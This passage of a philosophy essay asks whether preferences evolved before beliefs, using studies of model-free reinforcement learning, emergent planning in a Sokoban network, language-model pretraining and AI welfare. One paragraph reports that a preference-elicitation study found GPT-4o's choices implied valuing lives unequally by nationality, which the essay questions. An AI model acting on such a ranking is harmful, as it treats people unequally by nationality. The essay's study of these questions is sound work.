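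However, a table of values contains more information than the policy it produces. Someone who knew how the Q-learning agent's table worked could use the values of eating and drinking to calculate that a turn leading to food should be worth 9 and a turn leading to water 3.6. Going left is worth 9, so it must lead to food. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) proved that this kind of inference works quite generally. If each action always has the same result, the exact values for a single set of rewards are enough to recover where every action leads, except in special cases such as when two rooms are worth exactly the same.

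When results depend on chance, an agent's values under one reward function are generally not enough to reconstruct its world, because a sure reward and a gamble can have the same value. Letcher and colleagues found that the number of reward functions required is usually as high as the number of states, though it can be much lower if each action has only a few possible results. If each action can lead to at most three states, and we know which ones, two reward functions are generally enough. An animal with separate values for when it is hungry and when it is thirsty might therefore contain enough information to reconstruct a fairly simple world.

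This reconstruction doesn't refute the claim that Q-learning works without a world model, because only someone studying the table can carry it out. The agent can't put the information to any other use, so the information isn't a proto-belief.

Letcher and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulated two-jointed arm, which they trained to reach four positions. Its value estimates were quite inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model they extracted from those estimates had an error of only 0.00012. They used that model to train new policies that were nearly perfect at tasks the arm had never practised, including moving at a particular speed. The arm's controller had what they called "hidden generalisation capabilities", but the researchers had to extract the model and plan with it. A creature with such values would not yet have beliefs, but it would be in a good position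 to evolve a way of using its values as beliefs.

### Planning that nobody designed

Large neural networks complicate matters further because they can learn a model even when trained without one. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game on small boards with four boxes. It had learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

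Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on the network's activity. For each square on the board, the classifiers could predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These predictions usually formed a connected route from each box to a target. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced some that were blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, its plans improved.

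A classifier can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity directly. In one set of 200 puzzles, the player could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right first step to the long one. The network then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with around 30% when they added random patterns. Similar changes meant to redirect a box worked 56% to 81% of the time.

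Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some channels in its memory hold the planned moves, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative signals that travel back along a route and erase it, so another can replace it. Removing stored information from the 59 channels that hold plans reduced the number of puzzles solved by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the other 37 channels.

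This network had one fixed aim, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't imply that it had to have a model. But it faced a different board every time, and no list of reflexes could have covered them all. Variety in an agent's problems may make a model worth learning as much as variety in its goals does, as Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis would lead us to expect.

The network may also meet only half of Dickinson's standard. It seems to meet his belief requirement, because its pushes depend on what pushing does. But reaching a target has value for it only because of training. If one target became worthless, the network would presumably keep planning routes to it until further training changed its connections. It could then have plans without a desire that it could revise.

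Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The layout of their network matches the grid of the game, which probably made routes easier to learn. They did find evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, and in a network of another type. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined an agent trained without a model to play the survival game Crafter. They changed one thing in a scene at a time and observed how the agent's estimate of its prospects changed. They concluded that the estimates contained an implicit world model. This evidence is weaker, since an estimate that falls when an enemy appears could be just a well-informed value, and an animal with preferences but no beliefs would respond to a visible enemy in the same way.

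"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent learned and leaves open what it learned. Spurrett's existence proof holds as long as it relies on a small table that anyone can inspect. Learning from reward does not by itself make a large network an example of preferences without beliefs. Likewise, a slug's ability to learn from reward isn't evidence that it stores no information about its surroundings.

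### Language models as a case of beliefs first

Language models learn in an unusual order. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Developers then fine-tune them and train them by reinforcement learning to favour some outputs over others. The writing they learn to predict is full of events, actions and consequences, and Zhu suggests that predicting it may produce implicit representations of the world, although nobody designed the prediction stage to teach a model how the world works.

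After the first stage alone, a model can use the same stored fact to answer a question, continue a story or correct a mistake. That fits the definition of a proto-belief rather well. The model also ranks possible next words, but by how likely they are, not by what they would achieve. If a document seems full of errors, a well-trained predictor will continue it with more errors. At this stage the model seems to have belief-like states and no preferences of its own.

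Training evaluates the model from outside, by changing its connections whenever it predicts badly. This doesn't show that the model has preferences, since natural selection also evaluates reflexes from outside, and a reflex isn't a preference. A better argument that it has preferences is that it must represent people's preferences to predict what they do. To continue a conversation between a miser and a saint, it must represent what each of them wants. But a model can use these representations of other people's wants without ranking its own outputs by payoff. They may explain why later training can so easily give a model something like preferences, since much of the necessary structure is already there.

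If this is right, language models are a counterexample to the strongest claim about priority, that nothing could have beliefs unless it already had preferences. They are a far more impressive counterexample than the cleaning robot with a map. On Butlin's view, a system trained only to reproduce correct answers isn't an agent, but language models become agents when reinforcement learning makes them sensitive to what their outputs lead to.

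Language models show very little about evolution, however. A model that only predicts text does nothing for itself. Companies paid for its training and electricity because they expected to make it useful later. No animal's ancestors could have kept collecting information for that long before it helped them survive. The models also learned from text written by people, who already had both beliefs and desires.

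### Whether language models have preferences

After the later stages of training, models make choices that look like preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models tended to choose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from activity inside the models, which is some evidence of a proximal currency and not just an ultimate one.

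Some of the implied values were alarming, such as those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But it is doubtful that GPT-4o had any such preference. When a model must choose between two options, small, meaningless tendencies can add up to a consistent ranking, even if the model would call the options equal when allowed to. The model might also be predicting how a certain sort of person would answer, in which case its answers would be consistent because it has stable beliefs about what people prefer. Evidence from the model's internal activity is open to the same doubt.

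A better test compares what a model says it prefers with what it does when its choice affects what happens next. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) did this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They asked models about their preferences, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose conversation topics, sometimes with penalties or rewards attached. The models' stated preferences reliably correlated with their behavior, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about their own welfare changed when the researchers reworded or reformatted the questions in ways that shouldn't have mattered.

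That instability counts against saying that a model has one set of preferences, but not against saying that it has preferences in each context. People's choices also vary with wording, and Spurrett expects biological preferences to be untidy. But developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which can leave a model with graded tendencies and no values. To test for values, researchers could give a model choices between options it had never had to compare, and alter the internal signals that seem to represent each option's value. If those signals were values, strengthening the one for an option should make the model give up more for that option in many different tasks, however the choice was worded.

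### Whether wanting alone could matter morally

A preference in Spurrett's sense doesn't have to be conscious. Hardly anyone believes that finding an empty room is bad for the Q-learning agent, which is a table with four entries. But it would be bad for the agent if frustrating any state that ranks actions were bad for whatever had the state. So wanting something without having beliefs could matter morally only if something else were also true of the creature.

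For many philosophers, the missing condition is consciousness, especially the capacity to feel good or bad. In *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Walter Veit connects this capacity with evaluation. He argues that consciousness evolved to solve an economic problem. Once animals had complex bodies that could move in many ways, they had to trade off the benefits and drawbacks of a very large number of possible actions. In his view, consciousness began with feeling good or bad about things, and richer experiences of the world and the self came later.

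Veit's account is close to Spurrett's account of why animals need preferences, but adds that the common currency is felt. If Veit is right, a slug that weighs food against danger might matter morally even if it has no beliefs. It is hard to explain why the currency should be felt. Q-learning and the virtual slug Cyberslug both make trade-offs on a single scale, and they don't seem to need feelings to solve the economic problem well. Veit can reply that their problems are trivial compared with those of a living body. But then feeling would depend on the complexity of the problem, and we would need to know how much complexity is enough.

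Other accounts base moral standing on agency, and these are less favourable to creatures that have only preferences. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) consider both kinds of account. They treat the kind of agency that might matter as involving states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps the ability to reflect on them. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what one's possible actions would bring about, though it isn't about moral standing. A slug with no world model wouldn't be an agent by this definition, but a Sokoban network that plans its pushes might be.

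The two routes can therefore rank the same creatures in opposite orders. A slug may have a better claim to wants that count than a language model that can describe its goals in detail if feeling matters, but a weaker claim if planning and reflection matter instead. Evidence that preferences came before beliefs can't show which view is right. On Veit's view, though, the earlier evaluation evolved, and the less it needs besides a body with competing uses, the more animals there are whose wants might count.
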